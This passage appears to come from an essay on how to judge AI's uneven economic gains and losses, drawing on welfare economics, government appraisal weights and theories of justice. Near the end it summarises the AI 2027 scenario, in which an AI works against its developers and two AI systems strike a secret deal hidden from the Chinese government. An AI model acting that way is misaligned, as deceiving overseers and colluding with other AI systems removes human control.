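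They are fairly optimistic about AI. In one of their models, machines can do all the work that people do, and the long-run gains go to the owners of whatever nobody can produce more of, such as land. A government can tax land without reducing the amount of it, so it can easily compensate workers. In another model, the government can't pay workers directly out of the innovators' profits, but it can still protect them by both changing the length of patents and taxing capital.

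These remedies need a government that can tax the winners and wants to help the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that innovators in a democracy should support redistribution because workers could otherwise vote against them. But people in a poor region can't vote in the country leading in AI, and their own government may be unable to tax that country's companies. The Manila clerks replaced by a foreign AI service are in this position. Compensation is therefore least likely for people who lose from another country's AI.

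The result also depends on how groups are defined. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that strict Pareto improvements are very hard to find when every individual is counted separately, since one entrepreneur's success can ruin another. They recommend tracking groups broad enough to matter politically or economically. This makes the analysis manageable, but a group can gain on average while some of its members lose.

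### Harsanyi's case for adding up welfare

The Kaldor–Hicks test adds up money. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding up welfare instead. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks risky prospects consistently, so we can give every outcome a welfare number for that person and rank gambles by their expected value.
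2. The overall ranking of prospects is consistent in the same way.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the overall ranking treats them as equally good.

Harsanyi proved that the overall value W must then be a weighted sum of the individual welfare numbers, u:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

To see why, suppose a fair coin decides between two futures. Each person's expected welfare is halfway between their welfare in the two futures. By the second premise, the overall value of the coin toss must also be halfway between the values of the two futures. By the third, that value can depend only on the individual welfare numbers. A weighted sum always gives the halfway value, but a rule that gives extra credit for helping the badly off generally does not.

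If an outcome is better whenever someone gains and no one loses, the weight on each person's welfare is positive. If we also measure everyone's welfare on a common scale and treat people alike, the weights are equal. Forethought's method of scoring futures through gambles needs only the second premise, so it can accommodate views that care about equality. Anyone who also accepts the other two premises has to add up welfare.

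The main objection to adding up welfare is that the total does not depend on how welfare is distributed. If two people have welfare of 10 and 0, the total is the same as if both have 5. The distribution of income still affects the total, however. If every doubling of income adds one unit of welfare, X adds about 6.7 units in total and Y adds 11.8, so Y ranks first. Harsanyi's theorem excludes only the further step of giving priority to people with low welfare, a step Bostrom used to argue for an earlier launch of superintelligence.

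The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose there is only one dose of medicine for two equally ill patients. Expected total welfare is the same whether we give it to the first patient or toss a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's numbers describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are. But critics who reject adding up welfare and give extra weight to whoever ends up badly off can choose a prospect that is worse for every person in expectation.

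### An average that falls when inequality rises

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a way to put a concern for inequality into a single number in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970). His *equally distributed equivalent* is the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. For n people with incomes y₁ to yₙ, it is

[(y₁^(1−ε) + y₂^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

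The number ε measures aversion to inequality. If one person has half as much income as another, an extra unit of income counts 2^ε times as much when it goes to the poorer person, which is twice as much at ε = 1 and four times as much at ε = 2. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n incomes.

At ε = 2, the calculation for X is

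10 / (2/400 + 5/30 + 3/3) = 8.5

The three poor people together contribute 1 to a denominator of about 1.17, so their incomes largely determine the result. The two richest people contribute only 0.005, so making them even richer would hardly change the result.

| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Without AI | Outcome X | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary mean) | 21.5 | 95.9 | 44.5 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 25.2 | 35.8 |
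| 1.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 8.5 | 29.0 |

Y overtakes X when ε reaches about 0.72 and is well ahead by 1. X falls below the world without AI when ε reaches about 1.5, so someone with an ε of 2 would prefer no AI to X.

At an aversion of 1, however, the index rises from 15.8 without AI to 25.2 in X, and the poor region's loss stays hidden. That region's income could fall by 87 per cent, from 5 to 0.64, before X scored below the world without AI. The index gives the poor region's loss more weight than the mean does, but large enough gains elsewhere can still outweigh it. Even at an aversion of 2, where the index falls, a reader can't tell from it who has lost.

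### Weights in government appraisal

Governments can apply the same idea to particular policies by giving more weight to a gain or loss when it falls on a poorer group. British officials use this formula from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending and regulation:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

When officials weight results by income, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for a group with half the median income as for one at the median, and about 0.4 times as much for a group with twice the median. They first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, and they must show the weighted results next to the unweighted ones.

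If we treat the ten-person world as one country, its median income without AI is 20. A unit of income gets a weight of 0.3 in the leading pair, 1 in the middle group and 6.1 in the poor region. With these weights, the total gain from X falls from 744 to 226, while the gain from Y rises from 230 to 312. Y ranks first, but X still counts as a large improvement.

These weights suit small changes better than large ones, because they are based on people's starting incomes and don't change as incomes rise. Once the leading pair have 400 each, another unit should count for only 0.02, but the fixed weight still counts it as 0.3. Even with an exponent of 2, fixed weights would give X a net gain of 66, although the Atkinson index with the same inequality aversion ranks X below no AI. This problem matters more for AI than for road schemes, because some AI forecasts might involve an eightfold rise in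 someone's income and few road schemes do.

The Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. If the poor region in X were abroad, the total would exclude its loss, whatever the exponent.

The United States briefly had a similar system. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, allowed agencies to use weights with an exponent of 1.4. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) asked agencies that used them to report the conventional total too, along with the net benefits for each group. It also said that the conventional total reflects a choice of weights, because it counts every dollar equally, whoever receives it.

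In January 2025 the White House ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so in February and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. No newer version appears to have replaced the 2003 one. The economist Kip Viscusi argues that any Republican administration would probably have revoked the 2023 circular because it helped new regulations pass a cost-benefit test. He thinks a centrist Democratic administration would probably have revoked it too, because of the weights.

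### What climate economists learned

Climate economists have argued about distribution for decades, because rich countries have produced much of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and poor countries suffer much of the damage. Some economists use models that divide the world into regions to find the policy with the highest total welfare. If an extra dollar does more good in a poor region, the best policy in such a model includes enormous payments from rich regions to poor ones, regardless of climate change.

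To avoid this, many modellers have used *Negishi weights*, which give a region's welfare more weight the less an extra dollar adds to it. If each doubling of income again adds the same amount of welfare, an extra unit of income adds ten times as much welfare for someone with 5 as for someone with 50. Negishi weights cancel this difference by giving the richer person's welfare ten times as much weight as the poorer person's. The existing distribution then counts as optimal, so the model's solution includes no transfers.

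Modellers used Negishi weights for a practical reason. They wanted to study emissions, and nobody was about to carry out a vast global redistribution. But the weights also make a dollar of damage count the same in a poor region as in a rich one. In *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (2011), Elizabeth Stanton pointed out that this is inconsistent, because the models assume that a dollar matters less to a richer future generation but cancel that assumption when they compare rich and poor regions today. *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* (Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues, 2021) proposes a utilitarian standard for judging countries' climate pledges.

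*Equity weights* do the opposite and count a dollar of damage for more when it falls on poorer people. Prest and colleagues measured how these weights change the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage to society from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate was $190 without equity weights. With OMB's exponent of 1.4, the estimate was between $400 and more than $1,300, depending on how much the model discounted future welfare simply because it comes later. The weights alone raised the cost nearly eightfold, since the median American earns more than about 90 per cent of the world's people. An exponent of 2 would raise it more than 25-fold.

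The dollar figures depend on which income is given a weight of 1. Prest and colleagues chose the median American income. Using a reference income from a poorer country would lower every weight and reduce the social cost of carbon. It would not change which policies pass a cost-benefit test, as long as the analyst weighted all costs and benefits the same way. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a weighted damage of $1,300 with unweighted costs in a much poorer country.

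A higher exponent gives more weight to poor countries today but less to future generations, because they are richer in the models. As the exponent rises from zero, the estimated cost of carbon first falls and then rises. *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty* adds that growth in average income can make future generations look richer even if large parts of society are not. A forecast would have the same problem if it discounted harm to later generations because AI had raised average income.

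Equity weights could also greatly change estimates of AI's benefits. Fan and Nguyen priced each hour that AI saves at the worker's wage. If incomes are proportional to wages, a weight with an exponent of 1 would exactly cancel the difference in wages, so an hour saved for a teacher in Malawi would count as much as an hour saved for a lawyer in New York. But Prest and colleagues weighted whole countries, so their method would still give a poor worker in a rich country the same weight as a rich one.

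### Keeping the groups apart

A government can also show the results for each group without combining them. Blomquist (2025), in *Advice on Guidance*, recommends reporting the net benefits for groups of interest next to the measure of efficiency, so that decision-makers can weigh the two themselves.

The British Treasury already publishes tables and charts of this kind for tax and spending decisions. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2025) sorted households into ten income groups and compared each group's position with what it would have been without the policies. It found that every group except the richest tenth would gain on average, as a share of income. Some households in the other nine groups could still lose, because these figures are averages.

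The baseline can change the size of a loss in such a table. *Distributional impact of tax and welfare policies* estimates that Ireland's 2026 budget left average household income 1.3 per cent lower than if taxes and benefits had risen with prices, and 1.9 per cent lower than if they had risen with expected wages.

The choice of groups can hide a loss completely. OMB warned about this in 2023 with the example of a regulation that affects only the poorest tenth of people but is reported in a table that divides people into quarters by income. If we merged the middle group and the poor region of the ten-person world into "everyone else", their average income would rise from 14.4 without AI to 19.9 in X, and the table would show no losers.

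A *growth incidence curve*, which Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen introduced in *Measuring Pro-Poor Growth* (2003), avoids broad groups. It lines people up from poorest to richest and shows how much income grew at each point. For the ten-person world, the curves would have these values:

| Position in the income distribution | Growth in X | Growth in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 30% | −40% | +200% |
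| Next 50% | +50% | +100% |
| Richest 20% | +700% | +100% |

The curve for X is below zero on the left, so the loss is visible. But the curve compares positions in the distribution, and different people may hold them before and after. Suppose AI lowers the incomes of three people in the middle group from 20 to 5 and raises the incomes of all three people in the poor region from 5 to 20. The distribution is the same as before, so the curve shows zero growth everywhere, although three people have lost three-quarters of their income. To find them, we would have to follow the same people over time.

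The best-known curve of this type is Christoph Lakner and Branko Milanovic's "elephant curve", which covers world incomes from 1988 to 2008. It shows strong growth around the middle and at the very top, but little around the 80th percentile, a group many readers took to be the working classes of rich countries. Adam Corlett later found that part of this dip came from changes in which countries the data covered and from how fast their populations grew. A low point on the curve is therefore a reason to look for a losing group, but it doesn't identify one.

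*Dominance tests* show which rankings hold under a wide range of weights. One common version adds up incomes starting with the poorest person:

| Total income of | Without AI | Outcome X | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poorest three | 15 | 9 | 45 |
| The poorest eight | 115 | 159 | 245 |
| All ten | 215 | 959 | 445 |

Y is better than the world without AI in every row, and would be at every step between the rows. Any rule that favors higher incomes and less inequality, and treats people alike, therefore ranks Y above no AI. X is better than no AI in two rows but not in the first, so the ranking of those two depends on the weights, as does the ranking of X and Y.

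This makes the test useful for separating disagreements about weights from conclusions that everyone who accepts those conditions should share. But it does not reliably detect losers. If the leading pair dropped from 50 to 40 and everyone in the poor region rose from 5 to 15, the new distribution would pass the test against the old one, even though two people lost.

### Who chooses the weights?

Some economists object to comparing one person's welfare with another's. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show whether a dollar gives more satisfaction to one person than to another, so these comparisons are value judgements. Kaldor and Hicks wanted a test that avoided such comparisons. But a government that acts on their test puts the winners' gain ahead of the losers' uncompensated loss, which is also a value judgement.

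The objection applies less to displays. To find out whether the poor region has lost, we need to compare its people's situation in X with their own situation without AI, not with the leading pair's. We need to compare different people only when we ask whether the loss is worth accepting. Someone who agrees with Robbins can therefore refuse to rank X against the baseline and still insist that a description of X mention the loss.

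Other critics accept comparisons but object to particular weights. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that the American weights assume everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, and warns that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient. With an exponent of 1.4, a dollar counts about seven times as much for a household with half the median income as for one with twice the median. A flood barrier that saved the poorer household $1,000 would therefore rank above one that saved the richer household $6,000. Both households could be better off if the government protected the richer house and taxed its owner $2,000 to pay the poorer household.

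That argument is good where the tax and the payment will actually happen, but much weaker between countries, because no world government can collect the money. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by the research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that conventional analysis has its own bias against people on low incomes. If analysts measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, people with little money will seem to value it less.

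The right exponent is uncertain. HM Treasury's guidance on discounting cites values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and uses 1.0 to compare people at different times. The Green Book uses 1.3 to compare richer and poorer people today. In the ten-person world, X ranks above no AI on the Atkinson index with an exponent of 1.3, but very slightly below it with 1.5, so people who reasonably disagree about the exponent can also disagree about whether X is an improvement.

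Publishing the exponents at which the ranking changes would help. The Green Book calls these "switching values" and asks officials to report them for uncertain assumptions. Here they are about 0.72, above which Y is better than X, and 1.5, above which X is worse than no AI. All the values the Treasury cites are above 0.72, so people who disagree about the right exponent could still agree that Y is better than X.

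Better weights can't make up for missing data. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) discusses modelling and data problems that arose even for American regulation, where officials have detailed records of household incomes. Forecasters of AI's long-term effects have far less data, especially for poor countries. Animals and digital minds have no income to put into the Atkinson formula, and even for a simple table, someone would have to judge whether their lives had become better or worse.

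## When does a loss to some count against an outcome that is good overall?

Some theories of justice go further than an inequality index and rule out certain trades between winners and losers, however large the gains. Under others, a loss is not unjust if everyone acted within their rights.

Utilitarians add up welfare, so they count every loss but allow larger gains elsewhere to outweigh it. Suppose again that each doubling of income adds one unit of welfare. In Outcome X, the poor region loses 2.2 units and everyone else gains 8.9, so utilitarians would judge X better than a world without AI.

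In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A student may accept a few poor years in return for a higher income later, because the person who loses now is the same person who gains later. That reason is missing when three people lose and seven others gain.

Rawls instead proposed the *difference principle*. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes him as saying that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". If we judge by income, this principle ranks the outcomes as maximin does, with Y first and X last.

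The difference principle protects the lowest position, not everyone who loses. If AI raised the poor region from 5 to 6 but cut the middle group from 20 to 7, the lowest income would rise, so the principle would favour the change even though the five people in the middle group would lose 65 per cent of their income. Rawls also meant the principle for the basic institutions of a single society, and he gave equal liberties and fair opportunities priority over it. He would not have applied it to the three groups if they lived in different countries, but later philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Simon Caney would.

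### Complaints from one person at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers another way to consider people separately. On his view, contractualism, an act is right if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Emma Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes two restrictions on the complaints that can justify rejecting a principle. People may complain only about effects on themselves, and we must compare their complaints one by one instead of adding them up.

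The table shows what each person gains or loses under X, in doublings of income.

| Each person in the | X instead of no AI | X instead of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Middle group | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Poor region | −0.7 | −2.3 |

If the choice is between X and Y, a poor person has the biggest complaint, because they would be 2.3 doublings worse off under X than under Y, while a rich person would be only 2 doublings worse off under Y than under X. If the choice is between X and no AI, people in the leading country have the biggest complaint, because without AI each would miss out on three doublings. Comparing people one by one can therefore favour the rich when they have more to gain than the poor have to lose.

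Scanlon has two ways to avoid that result. First, he allows a complaint to be stronger when the person making it is already badly off. Second, the poor can point to other options, such as a small transfer that would undo their loss and cost each rich person only about a hundredth of a doubling. The poor could then reasonably reject X if it came without the transfer, even if they could not reject it when no transfer was possible.

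If complaints are never added up, saving one person from death takes priority over saving any number of people from paralysis, which is hard to accept. Supporters of *limited aggregation* therefore add up complaints, but only those that are serious enough compared with the strongest one on the other side. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this would make its passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die however many passengers there are, because being late is too trivial to weigh against a death.

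Curran takes a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller loss is relevant to a larger one only if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller loss instead of saving someone else from the larger one. Suppose that an income of 50 already buys a comfortable life and that 3 is too little for food. A person in the leading country could not permissibly let someone go hungry to rise from 50 to 400. That gain would be irrelevant to the complaint of people in the poor region, even if two billion people received it. If people can live adequately on 3, the gain might be relevant.

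### Having enough and being free

Sufficiency views make that threshold the main issue. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, and that inequality above that level is not in itself a problem. If 10 is enough, Y is the only acceptable outcome of the three. If 4 is enough, the world without AI is also acceptable, but X is not. If 2 is enough, there is nothing wrong with the poor region's loss in X.

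Counting the people below a threshold can hide a loss. With a threshold of 10, three people are below it both without AI and in X, but their combined shortfall grows from 15 without AI to 21 in X. A forecast that reported only how many people live on less than $3 a day would have the same problem, because people already below the line can become poorer without changing the count.

Republican political philosophers focus on power instead. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere in someone's choices on an arbitrary basis. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. In the version of Y where the leading country controls everyone's AI systems, the other eight people are therefore dominated, however much their incomes have grown. More money would not remedy this, but a choice of suppliers or a court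 that could overrule the leading country might.

Almost everyone depends on someone. A patient relies on a surgeon, and a small country relies on the company that makes its vaccines. Republican political theorists therefore have to judge whether the weaker side can effectively object or leave, which is harder to measure than income.

### The libertarian reply

Robert Nozick agreed with Rawls that persons are separate but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that taking from one person to benefit another uses the first as a mere resource. He held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchange. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how the result could be unjust if everyone owned their money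 and chose to pay.

X could be just in the same way. If the leading pair built robots with their own resources and customers freely switched to them, the poor region lost sales it had no right to. Nozick thought that a medical researcher who invents a treatment and sells it only on the researcher's own terms leaves other people no worse off than if the treatment did not exist. The same defence would cover the family who kept the obstetric forceps secret.

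Nozick's theory does not justify every version of X, because it also requires people to rectify past injustices. X would be unjust if the leading country's wealth came from stolen land or stolen data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh question how one person's labour or invention can oblige everybody else to respect an exclusive claim, especially when many others contributed. A fair process can also leave people with too little to live on. Nozick accepts that such an outcome is just, but most people find that hard to believe.

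### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls suggested settling such disputes fairly by choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society you will occupy. He expected people to protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest average welfare. In the ten-person world, Rawls's chooser and Harsanyi's would both prefer Y to X if each doubling of income adds the same welfare. But if Y were unavailable, Harsanyi's chooser would take X and Rawls's would do without AI.

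In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed responses from 2,101 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from better and worse fields. The other three members were bots, although most participants believed they were human.

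In one experiment, an AI assistant could either help the players in the worst fields or maximize the total number of trees collected by helping the players in the best fields. One group of participants chose between these principles after learning which field they had, and the other group chose before learning it. Participants were promised a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest, but everyone received the maximum.

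| Study | Participants recruited | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic task | 239 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 times |
| 3. Real-time video game | 891 | 2.2 times |
| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 times |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference |

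If half the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72 per cent did so behind the veil. The first estimate is much less precise (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide.

The researchers then gave participants new fields and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice when it now meant going without the AI's help, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. Among people who had first chosen the largest harvest, those who had done so behind the veil were no more likely to keep that choice.

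Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drives these choices more than fear of risk does. In the first study, mentions of fairness explained 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk only 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have cited fairness for a choice they had made for another reason. Wording may matter too, since the effect was not significant without a label that mentioned "the most disadvantaged" players.

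The game also has limited bearing on when losses matter, because the AI only ever added trees, so neither principle made anyone worse off than before. The studies show how people share out a gain, and people might choose differently if helping one group meant taking something from another. Participants also had only two options, although earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for mixed principles that guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total. The researchers say in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that they would like to see whether the results replicate in other regions and cultures.

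### What AI developers might owe everyone

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give five arguments for this claim rather than relying on a single theory of justice.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's first argument starts from human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, but they mostly rely on more basic rights, such as those to food, health and education. If AI is the best feasible way to secure these rights and governments fail to act, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help. A developer might then have to provide a medical AI system for free where there are no doctors. The argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary to secure most rights.

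An argument from beneficence has no such cap. According to this argument, if we can do something extraordinarily good at minor cost to ourselves, we should do it, so developers should spread the benefits of AI widely. The obvious objection is that building advanced AI is very expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge the cost relative to the benefit. But by that standard, a company might have to give up billions because the world would gain trillions. The "minor cost" condition, which they introduced partly to avoid the charge that morality is too demanding, would then no longer protect the company much.

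The argument from circumstances of birth concerns inequalities that result from luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. If such gaps are unfair, the argument goes, developers should use AI to narrow them. Many people would agree that the gaps are unfair but doubt that a company that did not cause them has a duty to narrow them. Another objection is that money might do more good than AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the necessary transfers are not happening.

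The "global tree of knowledge" argument connects developers more directly to everyone else. On this argument, AI companies should give something back because they use centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research, other people's writing and minerals from distant mines. This is a good reason to pay contributors, but a fisher on a remote island may have contributed almost nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that nobody can trace every contribution, so including everyone is the most practical option. Even so, if people's claims depend on what they contributed, those who most need a share could be entitled to the smallest one.

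One argument is that people who benefit from an unfair world economy should help to put it right, and that AI developers both benefit from it and are unusually able to help. Trade rules, for example, often shelter industries in rich countries, and corrupt rulers can sell their countries' resources abroad. The argument depends on the disputed view that demanding principles of justice apply between countries. Even if they do, rich governments seem to have the first duty to change the rules.

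The five arguments support one another fairly well, because the poor region in X could appeal to most of them at once, but they do not determine how much the region should get. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that "something significant is owed to all", and allow inventors and investors to receive more. X fails this standard, but it is unclear whether an income of 6 in the poor region would meet it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also separate the right to benefit from AI from the right to a say in how it is governed, so a rich but powerless population could receive everything it is owed under the first right.

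They do not specify a method. Developers could release models, provide free services or share profits. If publishing a model would be dangerous, they could still share what it produces. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the claim would bind.

### Tiny chances for a vast number of people

Losses can also fall on people alive today for the sake of people in the far future. Curran considers a philanthropist who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. A hundred million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment. But it lowers each person's risk by only one in two million, whereas each patient faces near-certain death without the treatment.

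If we compare complaints one by one, the patients have the strongest. Limited aggregation can change this result only if a tiny risk of death counts as relevant when weighed against a near-certain one. Curran thinks it doesn't, because it would be wrong to refuse to cross a road to help a choking child just because there is a tiny chance of being hit by a car.

In a catastrophe either everyone dies or no one does, so the philanthropist would be wrong to reply that the research would save about fifty people, even if nobody can name them. That would be true if the risks were independent, as they are for many diseases. Here, the philanthropist can be almost sure that choosing the patients will not lead to anyone's death.

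Efforts to improve the far future usually have the same structure, because we can rarely be confident of changing it. Curran concludes that contractualists should generally prefer to meet serious claims now. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* reaches a similar conclusion for views that reject aggregation entirely. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* uses this idea to rank charities by the strength of the individual claims they meet per dollar instead of by expected value.

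Curran also presents a serious objection. A volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and a government can either remove the danger or save one patient. The expected death toll is 5,000, but by the same reasoning the government should save the patient. Curran suggests that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because over many projects and years it can be confident of saving someone. Long-term projects change the odds so little that no practical number of them would give the same confidence. However, judging whole programmes would let a government justify a useless project by including it in a successful programme. Curran accepts that some readers will see this as evidence against contractualism, and that perhaps no theory can both support saving the man on the track and permit work on catastrophic risks.

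The argument is much weaker where an action changes a risk substantially, as the eleven-year wait did in the earlier example of launching superintelligence. A young person would have a strong complaint against the early launch, and an old person who would die during the delay would have a strong complaint against waiting. A contractualist would have to take both seriously, even without considering the far future. It is doubtful that people who never exist because of an extinction can complain. Curran avoids this problem by assuming that future people have ordinary claims and that their number stays the same.

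In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that any plausible moral theory must respond to how much is at stake. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* defends their principle that we ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, there is no serious moral constraint against doing so, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) argues that longtermism is compatible with fewer moral views than Greaves and MacAskill claim. The disagreement is partly about what "stakes" means. If individuals' tiny moral claims do not add up, even a vast number of them cannot make the stakes high in the sense that creates a duty.

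Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that rejecting longtermism in principle is costly. Suppose that one person is alive now and two more will live in the future. We can give the present person a great life and the future people okay ones. Or we can give the present person an okay life, with two different future people who have great ones. Wilkinson shows that the future-focused option is better if we accept three assumptions:

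- Swapping which people have which lives makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
- If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better overall.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The first assumption implies that two great lives and one okay life are equally good whoever has them, so we can imagine that the original three people have those lives, with the present person and one future person having the great ones. The second assumption implies that this is better than giving only the present person a great life. The third lets us combine these two comparisons.

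Someone who cares about losses might reject the first assumption, because it also implies that the outcome is no worse if three people in the middle group swap incomes with the poor region. Another of Wilkinson's proofs instead assumes that we can compare any two outcomes with the same number of people, which De Jasay would also reject. But Wilkinson's results are about which outcome is better, whereas Curran's argument is about what we ought to do, and Curran accepts that long-term projects may do more good in total.

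Other replies try to reconcile the two sides. A talk in the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2023) proposed a different way to limit aggregation under risk, which its abstract describes as more plausible and compatible with longtermism. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals, because institutions have larger and longer-lasting effects. A law that required safety testing could reduce a risk much more than one philanthropist's donation could, so each person the law protects would have a stronger claim.

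### What a description would have to disclose

These theories need different facts, and the table of incomes in the ten-person world supplies only some of them.

| Theory | Facts it needs | What the income table lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up welfare | Everyone's welfare | How much welfare each income brings |
| Difference principle | The position of the worst-off, and basic liberties | Liberties and opportunities |
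| Scanlon's test | Each person's level and change, and the alternatives | Other options, such as a transfer |
| Limited aggregation | How serious each gain or loss is, and how many people have it | What people can do with 3, 50 or 400 |
| Sufficiency | How far anyone falls below a threshold | The threshold |
| Non-domination | Who can interfere with whom, and who can stop them | Any information about power |
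| Libertarian entitlement | How people acquired what they have | Any information about procedure |

A writer can disclose these facts without choosing between the theories. If a scenario mentions that the leading country could switch off the software in the poor region's hospitals, a republican has grounds to object, and a utilitarian can ask how likely a shutdown is.

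## How can a scenario be written so that losses show?

A scenario is a story about how the future could unfold, usually told in dated steps and in enough detail for readers to check whether each step follows from the last. It can include facts about power that a table of incomes leaves out. But no story can follow eight billion people, so the choice of narrator, place and end date largely determines whose experience it shows.

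A narrator inside a company or a cabinet sees the decisions made there and hears about the rest of the world mainly when it causes trouble. A story set in Washington can likewise include an American factory closing but miss a Vietnamese one that closes the same week. The start and end dates determine how much of a transition readers see. In the earlier example, AI lowers wages by a fifth for fifteen years and then doubles them. A story about this could accurately describe a disaster if it stops in year ten, or a boom if it opens in year twenty.

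### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known AI scenario is probably the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in a race with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and splits into two endings. In the hopeful one, the "slowdown", researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best AI is working against them, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company shuts that system down and builds safer ones. By 2030 a new age has begun that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". The AI Futures Project presents this ending as a forecast with optimistic technical assumptions, not as a recommendation.

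The main text has little about people outside the United States and China. In February 2028, some European leaders call for their own AI effort but lack the capability. The Middle East, Africa and South America, with well over two billion people, are covered in one sentence, in which they notice "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". In 2029, poverty disappears even in developing countries, thanks to a basic income and foreign aid. Around 2030, countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is under "obvious U.S. control".

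In the story, the wealth gap widens between people with the right AI investments and the rest of society. Everyone has "enough", but scarce goods such as Manhattan penthouses move further out of reach. In July 2028, the American and Chinese AI systems strike a deal that gives the American system most of the resources in space and the Chinese system the rest. The White House learns the real terms, but the Chinese government hears only a cover story. The Chinese system, DeepCent's AI, doesn't care about China at all, so the country's 1.4 billion people appear to get nothing from its share. The American system looks forward to colony worlds for "Americans and their allies".

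The Oversight Committee, made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, controls the AI systems. In March 2028 its members discuss whether AI should balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but they mostly avoid answering. The story leaves open whether the committee later keeps its power for good or gives it up to Congress and perhaps the public. Even if the committee gives it up, power returns to American institutions, in which a Nigerian or a Brazilian has no vote. The AI Futures Project correctly observes that a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, but the outsiders would still depend on goodwill.

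If we rearrange the main text by population and date, it looks like this:

| Population | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
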